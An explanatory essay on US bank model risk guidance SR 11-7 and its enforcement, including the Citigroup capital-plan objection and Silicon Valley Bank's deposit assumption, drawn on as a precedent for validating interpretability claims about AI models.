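# Bank model risk management guidance (SR 11-7) as a precedent for validating claims about AI models

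## What the 2011 guidance asked banks to do

SR 11-7 was a letter that the US Federal Reserve sent to its bank supervisors on 4 April 2011 about how banks should check the quantitative models they use to approve loans, price securities and estimate their own losses. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is five pages long. Most of the substance is in a 21-page attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve developed with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of US national banks. The agencies rescinded SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

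What did banks and their supervisors learn in those fifteen years about checking models, and does any of it help with checking interpretability claims? An interpretability claim is a statement about what an AI model represents or computes, based on an examination of the model's internals. For example, a researcher might report that a language model represents whether a sentence is true, and that she can read this from the numbers passing through one of its layers.

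With both bank models and claims about AI models, somebody has produced a result that other people would like to rely on but cannot easily check for themselves. One difference is that a bank can wait to see whether its borrowers default, while usually no later event settles what a layer of a neural network represented.

### From model validation to model risk

The guidance's predecessor was the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin. The OCC wrote it in response to cases in which bankers had lost money by relying on wrong price or exposure estimates, or by reading far too much into a model's results. In many more cases, the OCC wrote, banks escaped large losses only by luck. The OCC asked for an independent review of each model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. Validators were to be "as independent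 as possible" from the people who built the model.

The OCC also warned that a bank could change a model to get round a risk limit or hide a loss. In its example, a modest change to the assumption about how much interest rates will swing in future can reduce a bank's estimated exposure or raise the estimated value of its derivatives, and senior managers will probably not notice. The same bulletin described market prices as representing the "True Model" against which a bank could compare its own. The 2011 text omits that phrase, which would have been hard to defend after the 2008 financial crisis.

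In 2006, OCC staff told a workshop that examiners already looked for a validation process at banks. They called the process costly and described it in terms close to those of the 2011 guidance: evaluating how the developers built the model, verifying that it runs as planned, and continuing to look for evidence that contradicts it.

Many risk models failed to predict the losses of the financial crisis. American Banker's *OCC, Fed Set Stricter Guidelines for Risk Modeling* reported that regulators blamed banks' misuse of models more than the models themselves. That view explains much of SR 11-7's design, because more testing does not prevent misuse and someone has to monitor what people do with a model's output. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin that issued the new guidance to national banks, kept validation at the core but expanded the scope to how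 banks develop, use and govern models. In the OCC's announcement (2011), Mark Levonian, its senior deputy comptroller for economics, said that banks should treat model risk like other risks by identifying its sources, measuring it and controlling it.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the text in 2017 with small changes. Its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, did not apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

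### What counted as a model, and how one could fail

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be entirely expert opinion, as long as the output was quantitative. Every model had three components: an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into information managers can use. Banks had to validate all three, whether they built the model or bought it.

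A model's reports need validation because users can draw a false conclusion from a correct number. The OCC had given this reason in 2000, when it noted that managers often took a model's risk estimate for the worst case, even though the bank would lose more under some plausible conditions. The same problem occurs in AI research. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from an AI model's internal activations. It may classify very accurately while the paper's claim about what the AI model "knows" goes well beyond what the probe measured.

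The agencies defined model risk as the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Errors can enter at any point from the first design to the final code, through a bad theory, a badly chosen sample, a shortcut in the arithmetic, or flawed data. A model with no errors can still be misused, for example when a bank applies it to a new product, or when the market changes and nobody notices that the model is now working outside the conditions its developers had in mind.

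Misuse of models cannot fully explain the trouble in 2008. Some of the evidence comes from value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined the VaR figures of a number of large banks and found them highly conservative before the crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded the figures too often, and the bad days came in clusters. The paper also estimated alternative measures from the banks' own trading revenues. GARCH models, in which the estimate of volatility rises after turbulent days, did best in the crisis, with fewer such days and no clustering. Because a well-known statistical technique did better on the banks'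 own revenues, the results point to error in the banks' models.

The agencies expected model risk to grow with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of the decisions that depend on it. They also asked banks to look at models together. Models that share a data set or an assumption can fail at the same time, and a validator who reviews them one at a time will miss that shared risk.

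### The three elements of validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected for its stated use. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided it into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. A value-at-risk (VaR) model can illustrate all three.

A model is conceptually sound if theory and evidence justify its design, assumptions and data. Validators began with what the agencies called developmental evidence, the documents and test results that developers used to support each of their choices. Validators were supposed to question this evidence, and had to run their own tests where it was insufficient. For a VaR model, they would want to know whether the price history behind it resembled the markets in which the bank now traded. They would also want to know whether the developers had assumed that gains and losses follow a bell curve, and how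 much the VaR would change if that assumption were false. If a security had no price history and the developers used the history of a similar one, they had to justify the substitution in writing.

The agencies also wanted banks to compare the chosen approach with alternative theories and approaches. A developer can nearly always show that the chosen approach is reasonable, but showing that it is better than an alternative takes more work. A validator who never examines an alternative can't tell whether the chosen approach explains the data best or is just the only one anyone tried.

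The guidance also asked for sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input or a parameter slightly and watches the output. A large change in the output suggests that the model is unstable. Changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions, and setting them to extreme values shows where the model stops working. Managers needed a clear plan for acting on the results, whether by altering the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or starting again.

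The agencies allowed banks to respond to doubts about a model by adding a safety margin, but they plainly distrusted the practice. Picking an extreme point on a distribution is not cautious if the bank estimated the distribution wrongly, and a margin can keep people from fixing the model. The agencies therefore asked banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed.

Ongoing monitoring began when a model went into use. One part of it, process verification, involved confirming that the data feeds were still accurate and complete, that the code was correct, that only approved people could change it, and that a log recorded each change. The agencies singled out spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk.

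Another part was benchmarking, which meant comparing a model with estimates from other data or another model. For example, a bank might have a pricing model that is more accurate than its everyday one but too slow to run daily, and it could use the slower model as a check. Banks were expected to investigate disagreements, but a disagreement did not necessarily mean the model was wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. The agencies counted agreement as evidence in the model's favour but warned banks against taking too much comfort from it. They were right to do so, because two models that rely on the same bad data can agree closely.

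Monitoring also covered overrides, when a user ignores, alters or reverses a model's output based on expert judgment. Banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track their results. If overrides consistently turn out better than the model's output, the model probably needs rebuilding. This evidence takes little extra effort to collect because it accumulates during ordinary work.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. The OCC had given an example in 2000. Banks forecast how many homeowners will repay their mortgages early when interest rates fall, and they can compare that forecast with actual repayments every month. If the actual changes are consistently larger than forecast, the assumption behind the forecast is wrong.

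A back-test is a stricter form of this because it uses a period that played no part in building the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC held that good performance on holdout data (data set aside while fitting the model) was no substitute for a back-test. They did not explain why, but probably because holdout data often come from the same years as the rest, so a model can do well on them and still fail when conditions change. For models whose forecasts take years to come true, the agencies asked for early-warning measures in the meantime. When developers revised a model, the bank was to compare the old and new versions against real outcomes. A revision that did no better than the original probably needed more work before replacing it.

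### How much a back-test can detect

Value-at-risk (VaR) is close to the best case for an outcome test because the model produces a number every day and the bank knows its profit or loss a day later. The standard test comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors that sets capital standards. The bank counts the days in the last twelve months, roughly 250 trading days, on which its loss exceeded its VaR.

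Suppose that the model is correct. Each day then carries a 1% chance of an exceedance, and the bank should expect 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 of them in a year. If the days are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k exceedances follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The formula gives an 8.1% chance of no exceedances and a 10.8% chance of five or more. A supervisor who rejects every model with five or more exceedances will therefore reject a correct one in about one year out of nine.

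Now suppose that the bank's VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days. That is twice the stated rate, and the expected count is five. Yet this model still shows four or fewer exceedances 43.9% of the time, and the supervisor's rule passes it. Moving the cut-off only exchanges one mistake for the other, as the figures in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* make clear:

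| Reject the model at | Correct model (1% of days) wrongly rejected | Faulty model (2% of days) wrongly passed | Faulty model (3% of days) wrongly passed | Faulty model (5% of days) wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

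Because no row is satisfactory, the Committee set up zones instead of a single threshold. Up to four exceedances is green, five to nine is amber (yellow in the 1996 text), and ten or more is red. In the amber zone, a supervisor should consider other information from the bank about its model before acting, and the multiplier used in the bank's capital requirement rises with each further exceedance.

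Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Take someone who thinks a model is equally likely to be correct or to have a true exceedance rate of 2%. The correct model would have four or fewer exceedances in 89.2% of years and the faulty one in 43.9%, so a year's pass moves the odds from even to only about two to one in the model's favour. A fail, meaning five or more exceedances, moves them to about five to one against.

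The undetected faults can also be large. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a risk measure that covers 99% of days is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and one that covers 97% is 1.88 from it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision pointed out that the correct figure, 2.33, is nearly 25% larger than the other. A bank could thus understate its risk by about a fifth and still have a one-in-eight chance of landing in the green zone.

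More data would reduce both errors, but slowly. By the same binomial calculation, a bank that waits four years and rejects a model with fifteen or more exceedances in 1,000 days has roughly a one in ten chance of rejecting an accurate model, and roughly the same chance of accepting the 2% model. Few trading portfolios or models stay the same for that long.

All of this assumes that days are independent, which they aren't in real markets. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that exceedances clustered during the crisis, a sign that a model adjusts too slowly when markets turn. A yearly count hides such clusters, so the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to check for them, and to test the model's other percentiles as well as the headline one. A count also fails to detect excessive caution, because a model with no exceedances falls in the green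 zone. The same paper found bank VaR overly conservative before and after the crisis. A validator who counted exceedances before the crisis would have seen little to worry about in models that then did badly during it.

A bank must also define the outcome it compares with the model's forecast. Its actual daily profit includes trades made after the model ran and may include fees, which can hide a fault in the model. The bank can instead calculate what it would have earned if it had held the previous evening's positions unchanged. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to count the days when losses exceeded the forecast under both definitions, and uses the higher count.

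A test with 250 clean numerical outcomes a year cannot reliably distinguish a correct model from one that fails at twice its stated rate. When a claim has fewer or vaguer outcomes, a passed test is even weaker evidence, and validation depends more on conceptual soundness and on the reviewers.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was what the Federal Reserve and OCC called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Even an excellent critique does not meet this definition if the bank ignores it. The agencies said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

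The guidance said that validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in its passing. Banks could reinforce this by tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The guidance considered a model's users less reliable as checkers, even though a bad model costs them money, because they are less likely to object to output that helps them than to output that hurts them. They also focus on the parts that affect their own results or pay and may overlook the rest. And they may decide that a model is safe because the decisions they based on it have gone well so far.

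Competence meant both technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. This requirement can conflict with independence, because the people who understand a complicated model best are often the ones who built it. The agencies considered developers an important source of information, but not a sufficient one. They let developers and users do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own.

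Influence meant having explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and a manager with enough standing to make sure someone acted on them. Risk control staff were to have the power to restrict a model's use.

A bank can meet all of these conditions on its organisation chart without meeting them in practice, and the agencies seem to have anticipated this. They wrote that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". To judge influence, they proposed looking for a pattern of actual cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. The FDIC kept both tests word for word.

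The test of influence is good mainly because an outsider can apply it without understanding the models. The outsider can ask for a list of the models that changed last year because a validator objected. If a bank has hundreds of models and the list is empty, that is strong evidence that its validators have little influence, though it is not conclusive. Good developers would leave validators fewer problems to find, and a bank that knew an examiner was counting could pad the list with trivial corrections. The agencies did not say how long the list should be.

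Under SR 11-7, a bank's internal auditors were to assess whether validators had the right incentives to discover and report problems, without repeating the validation themselves. Auditors who had done validation work could not take part in that assessment. Banks could also hire outside reviewers, as long as someone inside the bank could understand and evaluate their work.

### Records, yearly reviews and models that no one could validate in time

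The guidance asked every bank to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry would give the model's purpose, its actual use and any restrictions on it, its inputs (which might be the outputs of other models), the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. One party had to keep the inventory for the whole firm, because otherwise nobody could see which models depended on one another.

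SR 11-7 asked banks to document each model well enough that people unfamiliar with it could understand how it operates, what its limits are and which assumptions matter most. The OCC had noted in 2000 that the most rigorous banks went further and documented enough for someone else to replicate the model exactly. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and they told banks to provide incentives to do it.

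The guidance also asked banks to review each model at least once a year to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. The review could simply affirm the earlier validation. Separately, the agencies called full revalidation "at some fixed interval" good practice, but they did not specify the interval. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) restates that the OCC's guidance never required community banks to validate their models annually.

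The guidance also covered models that failed validation and models that came into use before they could be properly validated. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. When a new model had too little data for validation, nobody had shown it to be wrong, so the bank could still use it. But the bank had to document the missing validation, disclose it in reports to users and senior managers, and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls. Several controls mentioned elsewhere in the guidance could serve this purpose, including limits on use, closer monitoring, a second model alongside the first, and a larger capital cushion. Banks were to take a similar approach when vendors would not reveal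 their models' code, relying more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and their own record of outcomes.

This may turn out to be the most useful rule in the document for interpretability claims, because it lets people act on a model that nobody has fully validated as long as they tell everyone who relies on it that validation is incomplete. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions from the normal validation procedures. The agencies wanted timelines for finishing the work and limits on the model's use in the meantime, but they left a gap by not saying how long an exception could last.

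## How bank examiners enforced the guidance

SR 11-7 set no penalties, and a bank that ignored it broke no law. Whether banks followed it depended on examiners, who inspect a bank's finances and practices for its supervisor. Examiners could not fine a bank for a careless validation report, but they could criticize it in writing, demand a correction and lower the bank's ratings. For some years, the Federal Reserve could also stop a large bank from raising its dividend if its modelling was weak.

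### From a finding to a public order

An examination starts with a request for documents and meetings with managers. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them full time. When examiners object to something, their mildest response is a spoken observation or a written advisory, neither of which is a formal finding. A more serious response is a matter requiring attention, a confidential written finding that the bank must correct a practice. For pressing problems, examiners issue a matter requiring immediate attention.

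Few of these findings become public. One appears in a letter the Federal Reserve (2022) sent in August 2022 to the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed less than seven months later. When the bank projected its allowance for loan losses, it added a constant amount under both normal conditions and a hypothetical recession. The examiners wrote that this lacked conceptual soundness and did not respond to the state of the economy. A recession forecast is supposed to show how losses grow as the economy shrinks, which a constant amount can't do.

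Examiners also rate each bank, normally once a year. The main scale is CAMELS, whose letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on each of these and overall. Holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets get separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Those ratings run from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2", according to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision. Neither system has a rating for models, so a bad model lowers a rating only if examiners think it weakens something they do rate, such as the bank's grasp of its market risk.

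A holding company rated "Deficient" no longer counts as "well managed", a legal status it needs for some acquisitions and new lines of business. Even "Deficient-1", the milder of the two "Deficient" ratings, creates a presumption that the supervisor will take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank agrees to fix specific problems.

The last step is a formal order, which is public and legally binding. An agency can issue one only if it shows that the bank broke a law or did something unsafe or unsound. Departing from SR 11-7 is not enough by itself.

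| Step | Who normally knows | What it can cost the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Observation or advisory | The bank and its supervisors | Little, unless examiners return to the subject |
| Matter requiring attention | The bank and its supervisors | Staff time, consultants, new systems |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank and its supervisors | The same, sooner and with the board involved |
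| Lower rating | The bank and its supervisors | Limits on expansion, closer supervision |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually the bank and its supervisors | Specific commitments that supervisors track |
| Formal order | Everyone | Binding duties, possible fines, damage to reputation |

### What an examiner asked a bank to show

In August 2021 the OCC published a booklet on model risk management for its examiners, part of its Comptroller's Handbook series. It reprinted the 2011 guidance and added examination procedures. The OCC (2026) withdrew the booklet together with its own version of SR 11-7.

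Examiners began by reading audit reports, papers from earlier examinations, the bank's list of unresolved problems, and its board and committee minutes. They then asked managers what had changed since the last examination and why, and chose their procedures based on the answers. The OCC told examiners that they would seldom need every step and could ask the agency's economists for help.

The examiner's work led to two ratings, one for the amount of risk the bank's models created (low, moderate or high) and one for how well the bank managed that risk (strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak). A bank with many complicated models could therefore be rated high for risk and strong for management.

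Examiners did much of their work by requesting records and reading them critically. They looked for known faults in each model in the inventory and for any exceptions to the bank's own policy. They also read a sample of model documents to see whether they were clear enough for an outsider to understand.

The examiner also reviewed a sample of validation reports. She checked whether the validators had covered all three elements of validation, whether a manager could understand the summary, and whether the summary stated the model's main limitations. If validators had found serious faults, she checked whether the bank had acted on them.

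Several of the procedures dealt with overlays, which are adjustments that people make to a model's output. For example, managers might raise a forecast of loan losses because they think the economy is weaker than the data show. The OCC told examiners to check that the bank justified its overlays, reported results with and without them, and worked on the fault that made them necessary. Without these checks, a bank can rely for years on an overlay that was meant to be temporary instead of fixing the model.

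Nearly all of these steps review the bank's own validation work. An examiner who followed them would learn whether validators had back-tested a value-at-risk model, but she would not usually rerun the back-test herself. A large bank has hundreds of models, so she could hardly do anything else, but her conclusions were only as good as her reading of other people's reports. One procedure was to determine whether validators had the authority to challenge developers, and the sample of reports was her best opportunity to see whether they had ever used it.

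The OCC also considered models whose outcomes nobody can fully observe. A bank that searches its transactions for money laundering never learns how much took place, so it may have nothing to back-test against. Examiners accepted two substitutes. The bank could count how many of the model's alerts led to a report of suspicious activity, and it could have people check a sample of the transactions the model didn't flag for missed cases. Anyone who checks an interpretability claim is in a similar position, and the second substitute is more useful to them because looking only at the cases where a probe fires cannot show how often it fails to fire when it should.

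### The guidance's legal status

Guidance does not have the force of law, and the Federal Reserve always said that SR 11-7 was not binding. In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the letter was nevertheless a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law lets Congress vote to overturn new agency rules. Agencies must send each rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect, which the Federal Reserve had never done with SR 11-7.

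GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act and that the Federal Reserve had to submit it to Congress. The Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which is an agency statement that applies in future and implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. SR 11-7 fit this definition because it came from an agency and set expectations for what banks would do from then on, which the Federal Reserve had based on its power to keep banks safe and sound. GAO pointed to a sentence saying that "all banks" should make their policies consistent with the guidance.

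The Act has three exceptions, and none covered SR 11-7. The first is for rules that apply to particular parties, but SR 11-7 applied to every institution that the Federal Reserve supervised. The second is for rules about an agency's own management and staff, but SR 11-7 concerned the conduct of banks. The third is for rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO decided that SR 11-7 did affect them substantially, because banks use models for lending, capital and other core business, and the guidance could lead them to change how they ran that business.

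The argument about substantial effect is the weakest part of GAO's opinion. GAO relied on two precedents. One concerned a government decision that changed which trees loggers could cut in an Alaskan national forest. The other concerned an unpublished agency paper that changed the method for calculating royalties on oil and gas leases. Both directly changed what outsiders could do or had to pay. SR 11-7 was less direct, because it affected a bank only when an examiner decided that poor model management threatened the bank. Still, banks did reorganise their model departments to satisfy examiners, and that effect seems substantial.

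The Federal Reserve told GAO that its supervisory letters created no binding requirements and that it used them to explain its views to banks and its own staff. It took no position on whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and said it was reviewing new instructions from the White House budget office. GAO replied that non-binding documents can also be rules. When Congress passed the Act, the Act's sponsors had said it would cover guideline documents and policy manuals that agencies may issue without asking for public comment.

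The two positions are compatible because "rule" has a broad meaning in the Congressional Review Act, and a document can be a rule that Congress is entitled to see without imposing a legal duty on a bank. According to American Banker's *GAO finds Obama-era Fed guidance should have been issued as rules*, GAO reached the same conclusion about two other Federal Reserve letters, one on recovery planning and one on the supervision of large banks. Tillis welcomed the decision as holding the Federal Reserve to the same standard as other agencies. The decision had little visible effect on model risk management. SR 11-7 remained in use for another six and a half years, and the OCC reprinted the text for its examiners in 2021.

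Meanwhile, the agencies were restating the limits of guidance in general. In 2018 they issued a joint statement, which people in the industry called "guidance on guidance", and in April 2021 the Federal Reserve adopted a regulation confirming that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. Under the regulation, examiners could still criticise a practice as unsafe and cite guidance as an example of a sound alternative, but they could not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance.

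The change in wording was small, but Federal Reserve staff later told the reviewers of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that they had come to feel pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before issuing a finding or taking enforcement action. No written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned Silicon Valley Bank that a memorandum of understanding about its information technology was coming, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

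### Capital plans and the Citigroup objection

The Federal Reserve had a much stronger tool in its yearly review of capital plans. After the financial crisis, the largest banks had to submit a plan showing how much they wanted to pay shareholders and how they would remain solvent in a deep recession. Unlike SR 11-7, this requirement was a binding regulation. If the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's plan, the bank needed its permission to make any payment to shareholders.

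The review had two parts. In the quantitative part, the Federal Reserve projected each bank's capital through a hypothetical recession and checked whether it stayed above certain minimums. In the qualitative part, it judged whether the bank's own planning, including its models, assumptions and internal controls, was reliable. The Federal Reserve warned that a bank could pass the first part comfortably and still fail the second.

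In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, even though the bank's main capital ratio fell only to 6.5% under the harshest scenario, well above the required 5%. JPMorgan Chase fell to 5.5% and Morgan Stanley to 5.9%, and both of their plans passed. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) gives two reasons for the rejection. Citigroup was not good enough at projecting revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global operations, and the scenarios it had designed for its own stress tests did not adequately reflect the full range of its businesses. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and the bank had not improved enough.

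The Federal Reserve added that no single deficiency was serious enough to justify an objection, but that together they made the whole planning process unreliable, which did justify one. The 2011 guidance on looking at models in aggregate rests on the same idea.

The Federal Reserve ran stress tests with its own models, but it still cared about the models banks built. It reasoned that a standard test, which applied the same scenario to 30 very different companies, could not fully capture each company's particular risks. Citigroup, for example, operated around the world. If its own analysts could not say what a crisis would do to those businesses, a good score on the common test was only partly reassuring.

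BuzzFeed News' *Federal Reserve Rejects Citi's Buyback And Dividend Plans* (2014) reported that Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its quarterly dividend to five cents. After the rejection, the bank had to continue its existing programme of a $1.2 billion buyback and a one-cent dividend. Its shares fell by more than 5% in after-hours trading. Citigroup originally had until June to submit a new plan. The Federal Reserve's *Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions* (2014) moved the deadline to January 2015 at the request of Citigroup and three other banks, and allowed no increase in payments until the agency had approved the new plans.

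The American subsidiaries of HSBC, RBS and Santander also failed on qualitative grounds. RBS Citizens had the fifth-highest stressed capital ratio of the 30 companies, at 9.0%. Only Zions failed on quantitative grounds.

An objection was the quickest and most public penalty connected with modelling. A confidential finding goes to a bank's managers and directors, while every shareholder learned from an objection that the Federal Reserve did not trust the bank's planning. But outsiders could not check the judgment. The published explanation for Citigroup is one paragraph long and names no model. A bank could reasonably complain that it did not know what standard it had to meet.

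The Federal Reserve ended qualitative objections for most large banks in March 2019. It said that the banks had become much better at capital planning and that examiners could handle any remaining weaknesses through ordinary supervision. A few banks newer to the reviews remained subject to the objections for a little longer. From then on, a large bank with poor models faced mainly confidential findings and ratings, which could work slowly, as the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank shows.

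### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. Its parent had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. Federal insurance did not cover most of the deposits, and SVB had invested them mainly in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

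The bank measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. One model forecast the next year's net interest income, which is what the bank earns on its assets minus what it pays for its funding. The other measure, the economic value of equity, covered a much longer period. It is the present value of everything the bank will receive minus the present value of everything it will pay out, and the bank calculated how far it would fall if rates rose.

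The second measure depends heavily on an assumption about deposits. Customers can withdraw them at any time, so the bank has to guess how long they will stay. It expresses the guess as a duration, which is roughly the average number of years until payment. Duration also shows how sensitive a present value is to interest rates. If rates rise by one percentage point, a duration of three years means a fall of about 3%. For a bank with assets A and liabilities L, the change in the value of equity is approximately:

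change in equity ≈ −(duration of assets × A − duration of liabilities × L) × change in rates

A hypothetical bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of 3.5 years, $185 billion of liabilities with a duration of 2 years, and $15 billion of equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, its assets lose $7.0 billion in value and its liabilities shrink by $3.7 billion, so its equity falls by $3.3 billion, or 22%. If the bank's limit on this loss is 15%, it could sell long-dated bonds to get back under the limit. It could also decide that depositors will keep their money in the bank longer than it had thought, and assume a duration of 3 years for its liabilities. The liabilities would then shrink by $5.55 billion, and the reported loss of equity would be $1.45 billion, or about 10%, which is within the limit even though the bank holds the same bonds and deposits as before.

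SVB did something very similar in April 2022. It had been exceeding its limit for the economic value of equity on and off since 2017, and it now lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the change made the risk look smaller without reducing it. The reviewers considered the assumption unsubstantiated. Most of the deposits were new, the bank had little history to draw on, its customers were unusual, and rates were rising quickly, which tends to make depositors leave sooner.

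The OCC had warned about this manoeuvre in 2000. A validator who asked the ordinary questions about conceptual soundness would have objected to the new assumption. But SVB did no back-testing of its interest-rate models and little sensitivity testing, and its financial risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. The internal auditors had reported wrong data inputs and poor governance of the models since December 2020. They had some of the competence described in SR 11-7 but lacked the influence to get the problems fixed.

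Supervisors knew about much of this at the time:

| Date | At SVB | Among supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank exceeds its long-term limit and does not back-test | Examiners notice both and issue no formal finding |
| January 2022 | Managers discuss a longer deposit duration with supervisors | The supervisory team hears of a change that does not match the bank's experience |
| April 2022 | The bank makes the change and presents a list of gaps in its own rate-risk management | Supervisors document no concerns |
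| August 2022 | The bank has removed its last hedges against rising rates | Supervisors downgrade governance and leave market risk at "Satisfactory" |
| October 2022 | Managers say that net interest income will fall | A first discussion of the yearly ratings again leaves market risk at "Satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | The bank plans changes to its balance sheet | Supervisors issue a finding on the interest-rate model and plan a downgrade |
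| March 2023 | The bank fails | The finding is still open and the downgrade unissued |

Examiners discussed the finding with the bank's managers and sent it the next day in a letter dated 15 November 2022, the Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022). They wrote that the bank's simulations of interest-rate risk were "not reliable". The model had forecast that net interest income would rise as rates rose, but income had fallen. This is outcomes analysis in its simplest form, and the examiners needed no statistical test because the forecast was in the wrong direction.

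Supervisors had first heard about the deposit assumption ten months earlier. They could have criticised it then on conceptual grounds, but they waited until events had contradicted a different part of the bank's modelling. Going by the Federal Reserve's published synopsis, the matter requiring attention was about the income forecasts rather than the deposit assumption. The bank failed 115 days later without having corrected the problem.

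The delay had practical causes. When SVB was smaller, a single examiner had two or three weeks to review its interest-rate risk and investments, and sometimes its liquidity and model risk management as well. The larger team that took over in 2021 put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. Market risk had a low priority because it was rated satisfactory, which made examiners less likely to discover that the rating was wrong. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

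Other parts of the Federal Reserve had seen the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from late 2021 that noted SVB had breached its limit. A special report in June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their core capital. SVB was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller.

SVB did much the same with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own version of the test, with a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August. In October the bank changed its assumptions about loan commitments and payments during the day, and the modelled need for cash fell by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in 2023. In their unfinished assessment, they questioned another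 assumption, that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first 30 days.

### How much of the collapse was the models' fault

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Washington Mutual's customers had withdrawn $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008, and no ordinary liquidity model would have forecast a run as fast as SVB's.

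The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* puts most of the blame on SVB's directors and managers. They relied on large uninsured deposits from a close-knit group of customers who could withdraw their money at the same time. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the collateral arrangements to borrow quickly. The reviewers thought, however, that better preparation would probably only have made the failure more orderly. The summary also blames the supervisors and the Federal Reserve's decision to relax standards for banks of SVB's size after Congress changed the law in 2018.

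Of the two interest-rate models, only the income model was wrong. It showed the bank gaining from higher rates and losing from lower ones, so managers sold the hedges that would have protected it when rates rose. The economic-value model had produced correct warnings for years, but managers changed an assumption in it when the warnings became inconvenient. The breaches were reported to the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew, and the board had left the economic-value measure out of its statement of how much risk it would accept.

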